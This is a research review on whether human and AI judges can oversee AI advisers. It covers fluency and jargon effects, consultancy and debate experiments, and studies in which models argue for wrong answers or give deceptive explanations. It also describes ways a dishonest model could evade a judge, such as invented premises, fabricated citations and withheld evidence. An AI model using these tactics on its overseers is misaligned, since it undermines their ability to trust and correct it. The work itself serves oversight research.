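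The puzzle result did not replicate. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it and found no effect on how many problems people solved. Hard-to-read fonts slowed readers down slightly, but there was little sign that they used the extra time to think. The Moses question is closer to what an oversight judge does, because it tests whether people notice an error in a sentence. The pooled data don't show whether hard-to-read fonts help with that task, but they remove the best-known reason to expect that difficulty helps in general.

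There is even some evidence that ease may help people spot falsehoods. In *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency*, 1,019 participants did an easy or a difficult task before trying to identify misinformation. Some read a message about technology regulation in plain or pedantic words, and others had to name two or eight leaders of technology companies. Participants who found the task easier felt more capable of understanding current events, and those who felt more capable were better at telling true information from false.

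In this study, the ease came from an earlier task rather than from the claims participants judged, and the evidence for the later steps in the chain is correlational. Ease seems to raise people's confidence in themselves, as it did in the research on science texts, where more confident readers were less inclined to ask an expert. Whether that confidence leads to better judgment or less checking probably depends on whether readers have a way to tell that a claim is wrong. These findings are not a reason for an AI system to write badly to keep its judge alert.

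### Confident tone

A text can be easy to read and still express a lot of doubt, so confidence needs separate treatment. People also judge confidence from more than words. Colombatto and Fleming (2026) ran seven experiments for *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*. In most of them, participants watched someone or something make choices and rated how confident it seemed, from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, they watched what they took to be another person and a robot choose which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. Both sets of choices were generated from the same data, so they were equally accurate and fast, but participants rated the robot's confidence at 54 and the person's at 46.

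The gap remained when the experimenters replaced the robot with a "computer algorithm" (57 against 48), and it shrank when the question was which of two countries had more people (63 against 59). There was no overall difference when the task was to name the emotion on a face. In another experiment, participants chose first and then received advice. They changed their minds more often when the conflicting advice came from an algorithm.

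Prior beliefs about ability explain at least some of this. In the last experiment, participants watched one algorithm get 79% of its choices right and another get 54%. The researchers then made the two equally accurate, but the one with the better earlier record still seemed more confident to participants. Prior beliefs may also explain why an AI label raised trust here but lowered trust in headlines. People expect machines to be good at detecting patterns and remembering populations, and may expect less of them as journalists.

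None of these experiments involved prose, but they suggest that a judge may think an AI system is confident even when its words don't express confidence. If so, removing emphatic phrases would only partly solve the problem.

Explicit statements of confidence have a more direct effect. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) found that people were more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation when it expressed high confidence, even if the recommendation was wrong. Low confidence led them to reject recommendations that were right. But when 373 people were given an AI model's verdicts on whether statements were lies, they went against those verdicts more often when the model was more confident.

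Paying attention to a model's confidence would help a judge tell true claims from false ones if models were confident mainly when they were right. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested five models on reasoning problems with known answers, and all five overestimated their chance of being correct, by 20% to 60%. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures may not apply to newer ones. A judge would still need to know how well a particular model's confidence tracks its accuracy before relying on that confidence.

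Polish can also raise credibility without making the tone more assertive. Ghafouri and Ferrara repeated their relay experiment with two texts about artificial sweeteners, one cautious and one assertive. After 100 relays, readers rated both versions as more credible, trustworthy and convincing than the originals, by 0.5 to 1 point on a seven-point scale. The cautious text may have gained partly because it lost its hedges, but the assertive one had few to lose. The relays had less effect on what readers said they would do.

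### Jargon and length

Jargon makes text harder to read and often reduces belief, but not always, which suggests that ease of reading isn't the only influence. Oppenheimer (2006) found that needlessly long words lowered readers' ratings of an author's intelligence, and Markowitz cites decades of research supporting the idea that simple language improves how people see scientists. In an experiment with 650 people, Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019), in *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, found that jargon made information about new technologies harder to process and readers more resistant to persuasion. Shulman and Bullock (2020), in *Don't dumb it down*, found that jargon made messages about flood risk and emergency policy less persuasive but had no effect on messages about COVID-19, then an urgent subject.

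Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks (2025) note in *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* that avoiding jargon can make readers overestimate their understanding and can make the author seem less expert.

Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, tested when jargon helps an explanation. Across nine experiments with 6,698 participants, they varied both the quality of the explanations and their wording. One question was why some candy gives off sparks when crushed. A complete explanation went through the steps from static electricity to visible light, while a circular one said only that crushing candy can produce light. People found the circular version more satisfying when it mentioned colliding "charged leptons", even though this explained nothing to a lay reader.

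| Average satisfaction | Circular explanation | Complete explanation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jargon | 2.81 | 4.40 | 1.59 |
| Jargon added | 3.49 | 4.32 | 0.83 |
| Jargon in place of plain words | 3.21 | 4.01 | 0.80 |

Jargon roughly halved the gap in ratings between circular and complete explanations. Different people rated the two kinds, but a later experiment that included both found the same pattern. In that experiment, adding jargon raised satisfaction with circular explanations by 0.80 and did not significantly change satisfaction with complete ones.

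Lay readers could tell that something was missing from the circular explanations, but when jargon was added, they assumed that the technical term supplied the missing part. Even invented words, such as "dryholysis" in place of hydrolysis, had this effect. Readers also thought that jargon showed expertise, but they thought so for complete explanations too, so respect for experts can't be the main reason why only the circular ones benefited from it.

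These ratings measure satisfaction rather than belief, and a circular explanation may still be true. Even so, this is the clearest evidence here that a feature of writing can make bad arguments harder to tell from good ones, but that feature makes text *less* fluent.

Adding technical terms usually makes a text longer, so the effects of jargon and length are easy to confuse. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, circular explanations scored 0.40 higher when jargon replaced plain words without adding length. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) treats the two separately and defines verbosity bias as a preference for longer answers whether or not the extra words improve them.

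Misinformation often combines several of these features. In *Alternative science against the corrupt elites?*, researchers showed 900 adults in Singapore false health claims, some of them made to look scientific with a formal tone, structured reasoning and made-up statistics. The combination raised the claims' credibility by d = 0.38, but the experiment can't show which feature was responsible. It also included no true claims in the same style, so readers may have found anything written that way more credible, true or false.

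### More acceptance or less discernment

The evidence suggests that most of these cues make people more likely to accept claims, whether true or false. Colour contrast made people say "true" more often, and stated confidence makes them more likely to accept both good and bad advice. The experiments on readability in longer texts mostly don't show whether it has the same effect, because they measured credibility or confidence without comparing true claims with false ones.

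Jargon is different, and some rhetoric may be too. *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* tested the effect of adding seven persuasion techniques to true and false statements, using large samples in Germany, France, Ireland, Italy and Poland. On average, the techniques slightly reduced agreement, but more for true statements than for false ones, which narrowed the gap in agreement between them. An experiment with only false statements would have missed this and might have made the techniques look harmless.

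Cruz and Lombrozo also reduced the effect of jargon by asking readers either to answer a follow-up question that required a complete explanation or to explain the phenomenon themselves. Readers then noticed more of the gaps in the explanations, and the advantage of the circular ones with jargon shrank. When readers had to produce their own explanation, satisfaction with the circular explanations that used jargon fell by 0.42, while satisfaction with the plain circular ones rose slightly. A judge who hears a single AI adviser could likewise try to explain the answer without the adviser's terms before accepting it.

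## One-sided advice: consultancy and explanations

When a judge hears only one adviser, no equally fluent opponent offsets the extra credence the adviser gains from good style, so all of it affects the verdict. The judge could compensate by being stricter, but only if they knew roughly how large the effect was. There is also nobody else to point out the adviser's mistakes.

### Assigned and open consultancy

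Experimenters usually study this situation with assigned consultancy, in which they choose the consultant's side at random. This gives them as many wrong answers as right ones, but it also makes consultancy easy for other methods to beat. Quanta Magazine, for example, reports on an experiment in which AI judges were right 76% of the time with debate and 54% without it. Critics consider assigned consultancy an unfairly weak baseline because it makes no use of what the consultant knows. If a model picks the right answer 80% of the time when it can choose, a debate that leads judges to the right answer 76% of the time is worse than just asking the model.

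Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed letting the model choose which answer to argue for. During training, the judge rewards the model for being convincing. Afterwards, people take whichever answer it picks. Roger argues that this is about as safe as assigned consultancy, even if the model might want to deceive people. Let c₁ be how convincing the model can make the correct answer and c₂ how convincing it can make the incorrect one. If c₁ is larger, a model trained to convince has to defend the correct answer to earn its reward, even if it would prefer not to. If c₂ is larger, assigned consultancy can't beat chance either. Assigned consultancy also requires a judge who can tell from a single argument whether it is as convincing as an argument for the correct answer should be.

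One of Roger's toy models suggests that open consultancy can even beat debate. Suppose that c₁ varies from question to question around an average of ε, that c₂ varies around −ε, and that both have a standard deviation of σ, much larger than ε. Take ε = 0.2σ. A judge who hears one assigned argument and accepts it when its convincingness is above zero will be right 58% of the time. A judge who compares both arguments will be right 61% of the time. But a consultant that knows the averages, and can't predict how the judge will react to a particular argument, does best by defending the correct answer every time. Its answers are then always right. (If it can predict the judge's reactions perfectly, it picks the more convincing side and is right 61% of the time.)

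All of this depends on the truth being easier to argue for. If ε is negative, the same consultant is always wrong. Akbir Khan, the first author of *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, objected under Roger's post that there is no reason to expect c₁ to exceed c₂ when the judge is not an expert and hears only one side. Khan's example is that someone could write plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a judge might accept either one alone. In a debate, the judge can accept only one, and the debaters' replies to each other can change how convincing each argument seems. Roger's toy model leaves out those replies, an assumption Roger calls somewhat unrealistic.

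For the worst case, Roger says that if you know false arguments on a question are at least as convincing as true ones, you should toss a coin instead of consulting an AI. That is right, but a judge will rarely know which questions those are.

In their open consultancy experiments, Kenton and colleagues left the final decision to the judge, which differs slightly from Roger's proposal. Roger commented that their results don't show what a model would do if it were trained to be as convincing as possible.

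Even open consultancy is hard to beat. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, know of no published test in which another oversight method outperformed it with human judges and a leading model as the consultant. To see why, suppose the model is right with probability p, and the judge overrides a share c of its wrong answers and a share f of its right ones. The judge beats someone who always defers only if (1 − p)c is greater than pf. When the model is right 75% of the time, the judge has to be more than three times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one, and at 95%, more than nineteen times as likely. As models improve, deferring becomes a better way to get a high score, although a judge who always defers catches no errors.

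People may already be using a version of this strategy. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people chatting with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model could alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on factual questions, successful conversations averaged 4.5 human turns and unsuccessful ones 5.6. Participants did best when they asked the model nothing further. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Harder questions probably also led to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't prove that questioning the model was useless. But someone who defers only on the questions they can't answer can score higher than either they or the model would alone, without ever catching the model in an error.

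### Right advice and wrong advice

Experiments that assign sides test an oversight method poorly but measure discernment well. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave participants a quiz of ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some participants took it alone, while others chatted about each question with a persuader, either another person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for successful persuasion.

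People who took the quiz alone were right 70% of the time. When Claude argued for the right answer, accuracy rose by 12.2 percentage points, and when it argued for the wrong one, accuracy fell by 15.1. Human persuaders shifted accuracy by 7.8 points in each direction. At these rates, listening to an adviser like Claude is better than working alone only if the adviser is right more than about 55% of the time.

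Liu and colleagues then tested DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model. They compared it with the human persuaders from the first study, instead of recruiting new ones, on the two types of question that both studies used. DeepSeek was significantly more persuasive than people only when it argued for wrong answers. But people already took correct advice from human persuaders 90% of the time, which left little room for improvement. In log-odds, DeepSeek increased acceptance by about 0.3 for both right and wrong answers, so the result doesn't show that it was especially good at deceiving.

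*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used harder questions about physics, logic and probability. Participants answered first, then chatted with an adviser for up to five minutes. In one experiment, the adviser was either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-5. In the last of five conversations, the adviser always argued against the participant's answer, in which participants had started out 90% confident on average. When participants were right and GPT-5 argued for the wrong answer, they switched to it 63% of the time.

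| Adviser | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Liu and colleagues) | 85% | 35% | 2.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | 46% | 2.2 |
| People, on the questions DeepSeek shared | 90% | 28% | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 92% | 35% | 3.1 |
| People (Jones and colleagues) | 65% | 33% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 0.7 |

(The last column applies the calculation from the worked example to the average scores. The two groups' experiments differ too much to compare their rows directly.)

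The gap is nearly the same for Claude and DeepSeek as for human persuaders. These models mostly made people accept more advice, whether right or wrong. With GPT-5, the gap is about half as large as with people, which would mean that judges also became worse at telling right advice from wrong. However, the difference in that experiment was not statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence.

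If the difference is real, it may be partly because people are poor liars. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, human persuaders who had to argue against their own original answer succeeded 74% of the time if the assigned answer was true and 26% if it was false. When they argued for their own answer, the figures were 56% and 43%. People who have to defend something they believe is false seem to show it. Irving and Askell noticed this cue in their cat-or-dog game, but a judge can't count on it when a language model is arguing.

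### Conviction or ease of reading

Liu and colleagues' AI persuaders won even though their messages were longer than people's and scored as harder to read. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, while human persuaders wrote 14. A standard readability formula placed Claude's messages at about an eighth-grade level and the human ones between third and fourth grade. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5's messages were also about four times as long as people's. If fluency means ease of reading, these results are not evidence that fluent text persuades.

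Expressed conviction is a better candidate explanation for Claude's advantage. Liu and colleagues counted "maximizers", words such as "absolutely" and "completely". Claude used more of them than human persuaders did, and quiz takers complied more often with persuaders who used more. In a statistical model with five features of the chats, maximizers accounted for 1.4 of the 7.9 percentage points by which Claude outdid human persuaders. Word count, the number of hedges such as "maybe", and emotional tone did not significantly explain the difference.

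That leaves most of Claude's advantage unexplained, and nobody varied the wording experimentally. Maximizers may just appear alongside something else that people find convincing, such as specific reasons. DeepSeek used maximizers more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall, which also suggests that conviction is only part of what persuades people. It would be worth repeating the experiment with a confident and a cautious version of each argument, for both right and wrong answers.

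### Learning to distrust an adviser

A judge who works with the same AI system for weeks may learn how often it is wrong. Jones and colleagues tested this by having OpenAI's GPT-4.5 argue for the right answer in all, half or none of four conversations with a participant. They then measured how often it persuaded the participant in a fifth conversation, about a question the participant had been unsure of.

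In the first experiment, 123 students found out the correct answer after each conversation. In the last conversation, they followed the adviser 95% of the time if it had a perfect record, 80% if its record was mixed and 61% if it had always been wrong. The students learned something from the feedback, but a majority still followed an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row. In the second experiment, 128 students received no feedback, and the corresponding rates were 90%, 88% and 89%.

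A third experiment, with 420 students, randomly assigned whether each student got feedback. The last question was one that the student had already answered correctly with high confidence, and on that question the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Among students who got feedback, advisers with a perfect record until then persuaded 67%, and advisers that had always been wrong persuaded 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

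The results without feedback are more relevant to oversight, because supervisors need these methods when they can't look up the answer. Supervisors could still include test questions with known answers, as long as the model behaves the same way on those as on the rest.

People who know something about a subject can partly tell good advice from bad, even without feedback. Across the first two experiments, when advisers first disagreed with a participant on a question the participant had answered confidently, they won 84% of the time when arguing for the truth and 57% when arguing for a falsehood. On the final questions, where participants had little idea of the answer, the first experiment found no advantage for the truth, with 76% of true claims and 82% of false ones succeeding. Liu and colleagues observed something similar. Claude's success with wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage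 points per question as the quiz went on, with no significant fall for right answers. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% confident in a correct answer that Claude opposed, their later compliance with Claude dropped from 73% to 61%. They could adjust in this way because the quiz was easy enough for them to catch some errors on their own.

Jones and colleagues also replaced the conversation with a single line in which the AI named its answer and gave no reasons. Averaged over all the conditions of the third experiment, this hint moved 17% of participants to the wrong answer on the final question, compared with 42% for a conversation. Deference to a machine that seemed clever therefore explains only part of the conversation's effect. The rest could have come from the arguments, the tone or the chance for participants to have their doubts answered.

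### Explanations of wrong answers

Many AI systems give a verdict with a short explanation and no conversation. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the explanation adds to the verdict's influence. The 589 participants rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI verdict, and could then revise their ratings. Half the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only "This is true" or "This is false", and others also saw a reason written by GPT-3.

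*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that a wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, so about 70% of the total effect came from the verdict alone. The deceptive and honest explanations did not differ significantly in length, reading level, sentiment or subjectivity, so differences in these features can't account for the results.

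Deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones, by 0.29 points on false headlines and 0.40 on true ones, a result that the titles of both versions emphasise. Some of this difference may arise because the researchers measured persuasion as the distance a rating moved in either direction. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up by at most one point if the AI calls it true, but down by as many as three if the AI calls it false. Deceptive explanations more often contradict what people already believe, so they have more room to change it.

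Danry and colleagues also examined whether bad logic helps people resist deceptive explanations. An explanation was logically valid if its reasons would establish the verdict, assuming they were true. Invalid explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.35 points less than valid ones. (One sentence in the earlier version states the reverse, but the coefficient and the abstract support this reading.) Invalid logic gave no significant protection when the AI called true headlines false. High scores on a test of reflective thinking did not help people resist deceptive explanations either.

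This is somewhat reassuring for supervisors, because a model defending a falsehood may have to make a bad inference. But a model can also avoid the bad inference by inventing a premise. An explanation that cites a nonexistent police report can be logically valid, and the reader has to know or look up the facts to reject it.

An error in the earlier version shows how hard it is to keep the facts straight. That version includes trivia as well as headlines, and one of its examples treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, even though flight recorders are bright orange. The published version bases its main findings on the headlines alone.

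Si and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 crowdworkers check factual claims with either ChatGPT's explanations or passages from a search system. Those with explanations worked faster than those with passages and were about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on the explanations when these were wrong.

The same researchers also showed readers ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim side by side. This reduced overreliance, but readers still did not do significantly better than those who used search results. Recchia and colleagues got a similar result in a preliminary experiment with 192 people and GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who chatted with it before answering were right 69% of the time, and those who also read its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time. Reading both arguments may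 have helped a little, but people were still no more accurate than the model alone. The two sides did not answer each other in either study, so these methods are weaker than a full debate.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues asked people to read a model's answers with explanations and estimate how likely each answer was to be correct. The participants had no independent way of checking the answers. They overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. The gap between their confidence and the model's accuracy shrank when the researchers changed the wording to reflect how sure the model was.

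Misplaced trust can be dangerous in medicine, and patients, like a judge who cannot see the story, often lack the knowledge to notice an error. In *People Over-Trust AI-Generated Medical Responses*, Shekar and colleagues had 300 participants judge answers to medical questions from doctors and from an AI. Physicians had sorted the AI answers into accurate and inaccurate ones. Participants could not reliably tell AI answers from doctors' answers. They found even the inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors', and said they would be inclined to follow them. Hölbling and colleagues found that language models did relatively better against human persuaders on health than on politics, although that result comes from the combined analysis they warn may be overfitted.

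### Research that misses the error

An obvious remedy is to give judges time and access to outside sources, as Recchia and colleagues did in their main experiment. They hired 106 freelancers in Britain to each answer 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants gave their initial view, read GPT-4's answer and argument, and spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI. They knew that the model was usually but not always right, and its actual accuracy was 75%.

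After their research, participants were right about 74% of the time, no better than if they had accepted every answer. When GPT-4 was wrong, their confidence in its answer rose after they read it and rose again after they researched it. One participant, whose confidence in a wrong answer had grown, explained, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. That is plausible, but some increase in confidence is reasonable even without bias. Suppose a search exposes 30% of the model's wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. A participant who starts 75% sure of an answer and finds nothing wrong should then be 81% sure, even when the answer is a wrong one that the search missed. To show bias, researchers would need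 to compare the increase in confidence with how often such searches find errors. The participants were also somewhat discerning, since they moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right.

Either explanation is bad for oversight. A judge who researches an answer and finds nothing wrong will approve it with more confidence than one who never checked, and anyone who reads the verdict later may take that confidence as evidence that the checking worked.

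Half the participants also received six research questions from GPT-4 for each item, intended to help them find errors in its answer. These did not improve accuracy (73%, against 74% without them), and in the first of two waves of participants they seem to have made it worse. Experts reviewed the questions for the answers GPT-4 had got wrong and thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer. Many would also have taken a long time to research properly. GPT-4 had just presented these answers as correct, and it wrote the questions without any new information about where the mistakes were.

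### When explanations make checking cheaper

Defenders of explanations reply that these experiments mostly used explanations that readers could not easily check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. Participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Over-reliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use, and how much money was at stake. Explanations reduced over-reliance when checking them took much less work than solving the maze. Tracing a legal argument back to the relevant cases is harder than following a highlighted path through a maze.

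The same reasoning favours a critique, a text that says what is wrong with an answer. A reader who has both a news article and a summary of it can check the claim "the summary leaves out the mayor's resignation" in seconds, however persuasive the critique is. Saunders and colleagues (2022), at OpenAI, tested this in *Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators*. They trained language models to criticise summaries and gave the critiques to people looking for flaws, who then found about 50% more of them. The critiques helped them find ordinary mistakes in summaries by models and by people, as well as errors that people had deliberately added to mislead the reader.

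But the same paper reports evidence that models may detect flaws that they can't or don't describe. A critique can help a judge with the errors it names, but a judge who sees no serious criticism may wrongly conclude that there are no serious errors, much as Recchia and colleagues' participants did after an unsuccessful search.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI later applied the method to computer code, training a model to critique another model's code. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the critic's critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and the critic caught more bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review code. It also described bugs that did not exist. A persuasive false alarm can be as harmful as a persuasive false answer, because it may lead someone to reject good work or "fix" code that was already correct.

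People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. These reviewers could read the code and test the critic's claims themselves. A judge who can't read the story can't test a critique this way and has to decide whether to believe it, as with any other well-written text.

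## Debate with human judges

A debate gives the judge a second adviser that writes as well as the first and defends the opposite answer. As in the worked example, equal polish should favor neither side. The opponent also has a reason to point out any mistakes it knows about. Such objections improve verdicts only if true ones persuade judges more often than false ones do.

### Two experiments in which debate did not help

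In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a long text to write convincing arguments for a right and a wrong answer to a question about it. Judges who had not read the full text then saw an argument for each answer. The arguments did not help them choose the right one.

The debaters in that experiment didn't reply to each other, so it was hardly a debate. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) added a second round of counter-arguments, but judges still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

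This experiment compared judges who saw the arguments with judges who saw none, whereas most later experiments compare debate with consultancy. Judges who saw the arguments did no worse, as one would expect if the persuasive effects of the two texts cancel out and neither writer exposes the other's error. This cancelling protects judges from being swayed by style but doesn't make them more accurate. To improve their accuracy, someone has to show them what is wrong with the false answer, and one or two short turns may not be enough to do that.

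### Skilled human debaters

Michael and colleagues let judges ask questions and decide when to stop, and they recruited practised debaters. Their 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. Judges saw only the arguments and the marked quotations. They were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). The researchers estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%, because some of the questions were ambiguous.

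The debates were also shorter (2.7 rounds on average against 4.0) and revealed less of the story (3.5% against 5.8%), so judges did not do better merely by reading more of it. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more believable when a well-informed opponent fails to refute it.

The comparison wasn't fully controlled. The researchers added consultancy partway through the study, and the mix of participants changed over the months. Judges also learned the right answer after each session, which would not happen in real oversight.

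Dishonest debaters often took longer to write their speeches, so the software held back both speeches until both debaters had finished. This kept judges from using slowness as a clue to lying.

Michael and colleagues also ran 87 debates and 76 consultancies with GPT-4, and found no advantage for debate: judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 writes fluently, but as a debater it quoted only about a third as much new text per round as people did, and judges rated it much worse at responding to its opponent (1.6 out of 5, against 2.5 for people). A fluent debater doesn't help a judge much if it seldom addresses the other side's errors. GPT-4 was also poor at deceiving judges as a consultant. They accepted its answer 74% of the time when it was right and 13% of the time when it was wrong, while dishonest human consultants fooled them 40% of the time.

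The researchers read the roughly two dozen human debates with wrong verdicts and labelled the causes of each error, sometimes several for one debate. The honest debater had failed to present important evidence in 46% of these debates, the judge had overlooked a clear argument by the honest debater in 38%, and the judge had stopped after a single round in 25%. They cited rhetoric and style in only two debates (8%).

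That 8% probably underestimates the effect of style. Judges may not notice that good writing has swayed them, and readers of a transcript can't see it happen. If a smooth speech by the dishonest debater led a judge to skim past the honest debater's best point, the researchers would most likely have labelled the mistake as inattention.

### More persuasive debaters

People and GPT-4 differ in many ways besides persuasiveness. Khan and colleagues varied persuasiveness more systematically by building 20 AI debaters from four language models. Some debaters wrote N versions of each argument, and a second model that had not seen the story picked the most convincing one (best-of-N sampling). Other debaters revised their arguments after reading critiques of them. Neither method used the correct answers, so both selected for persuasion alone.

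GPT-4-Turbo then judged a tournament in which each debater defended right answers in some debates and wrong ones in others. Khan and colleagues turned the results into Elo ratings, under which a debater rated A should beat one rated B in a share of debates equal to 1/(1 + 10^((B − A)/400)). They also rated each debater separately for defending correct answers and for defending incorrect ones. When a debater faces a copy of itself, the difference between these two ratings predicts how often the judge will be right. Equal ratings predict 50% accuracy, and a 200-point advantage for the correct side predicts 76%.

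If better writing made both answers more persuasive by the same amount, a debater's overall rating would rise but this difference would stay the same. If better writing mostly hid errors, the difference would shrink.

In the tournament, debaters with higher overall ratings had a larger advantage when defending the truth. When Khan and colleagues had debaters argue against copies of themselves on a new set of questions, the AI judge was more accurate with the more persuasive debaters, and the trend held with two other AI judges. Selecting for persuasion therefore helped the truthful side more than the side defending a falsehood.

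The stronger debaters also used more genuine quotations and longer ones, while the weaker ones more often made quotations up or repeated them. Better evidence would therefore explain the trend at least as well as better writing.

In consultancy, by contrast, judges became less accurate as consultants won them over more often, because best-of-N sampling helped consultants with the wrong answer more than those with the right one. Khan and colleagues suggest that standard training had already made the models good at defending correct answers but bad at defending incorrect ones, which left them more room to improve when arguing for a falsehood. In debate, the sampling would also help a model arguing for a falsehood, but it would help the opponent too.

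Both of these trends were measured with AI judges. In their main test with people, Khan and colleagues used their most persuasive debater, GPT-4-Turbo with the best of 16 versions of each argument. They trained 30 judges and kept 21 based on their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations. These judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions and were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. In a separate test, judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Letting judges question the debaters did not change their accuracy.

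A smaller experiment, with 519 verdicts on 32 other questions, tested people's judgments of weaker debaters. Judges were less accurate with debaters based on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 than in any experiment with GPT-4 models, which fits the trend. But accuracy was nearly the same with both weaker debaters, although their ratings were 139 points apart, while GPT-4-Turbo was rated only 62 points above the better of them. AI judges and people evidently aren't persuaded by quite the same things, so the ratings are only a rough guide to human reactions.

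Khan and colleagues also tested human judges on arguments of 80–110 words and 300–350 words. Accuracy in debates stayed between 86% and 92% in this and all their other experiments with GPT-4 models and human judges, so length had no large effect when both sides had the same word limit.

### Verified quotations and hidden evidence

Khan and colleagues used software that marked genuine quotations as verified, as Michael and colleagues did, and told judges to trust only those quotations. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey during the study, 81% said they mostly relied on quotations when deciding.

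The mistakes fit that account. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. In 74% of the consultancies they got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. A judge who asks for contrary evidence and receives none can't tell whether the consultant is hiding it or it doesn't exist.

Khan and colleagues then tested the effect of the debaters' own arguments, again with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Debaters could use only quotations, only their own arguments, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered accuracy because it helped the side with the wrong answer more than the side with the right one.

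Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring the harm that persuasive writing does in a debate. However, removing the prose removes the debaters' reasoning as well as their style, and the test didn't include human judges, who may need that reasoning to make sense of the quotations.

The quotations also make it hard to say how much judges gained from debate itself. People who knew nothing about the story were right 60% of the time, those with an assigned consultant 78%, and those who read a debate 88%. So 18 points of the 28-point gain came with a single adviser who was lying half the time but had to show the judge parts of the story. Adding an opponent accounted for the other 10, in part because the opponent supplied quotations that a consultant would have left out. The experiment can't separate the effect of those extra quotations from the effect of rebuttal.

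Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent an alternative story in which the wrong answer is correct, and the judge could not tell. Kenton and colleagues found that debate gave AI judges little advantage over answering alone when the judges could already see all the evidence. In that setting, an opponent has no new quotations to reveal.

### Claims people already have opinions about

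In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people have strong views. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. The researchers tried to exclude claims whose wording gave away whether they were true. They screened 650 people and chose 68 judges, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with sceptical ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o argued one or both sides over three rounds, citing sources, and judges could ask questions.

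Across 448 debates, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debate to 70.1% after it. Across 448 consultancies, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream judges and sceptics. Consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy from 63% to 56% but raised sceptics' accuracy from 59% to 64%. Among sceptics, the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

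Rahman and colleagues report separately how judges responded to right and wrong consultants, so we can estimate how much of debate's advantage comes from correcting excessive trust. Combining their figures, judges ended up agreeing with the consultant 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong. These judges were clearly too trusting. But the best possible threshold, calculated as in the earlier worked example, would have raised their accuracy only to about 64%, barely above the 61% they achieved before hearing the consultant.

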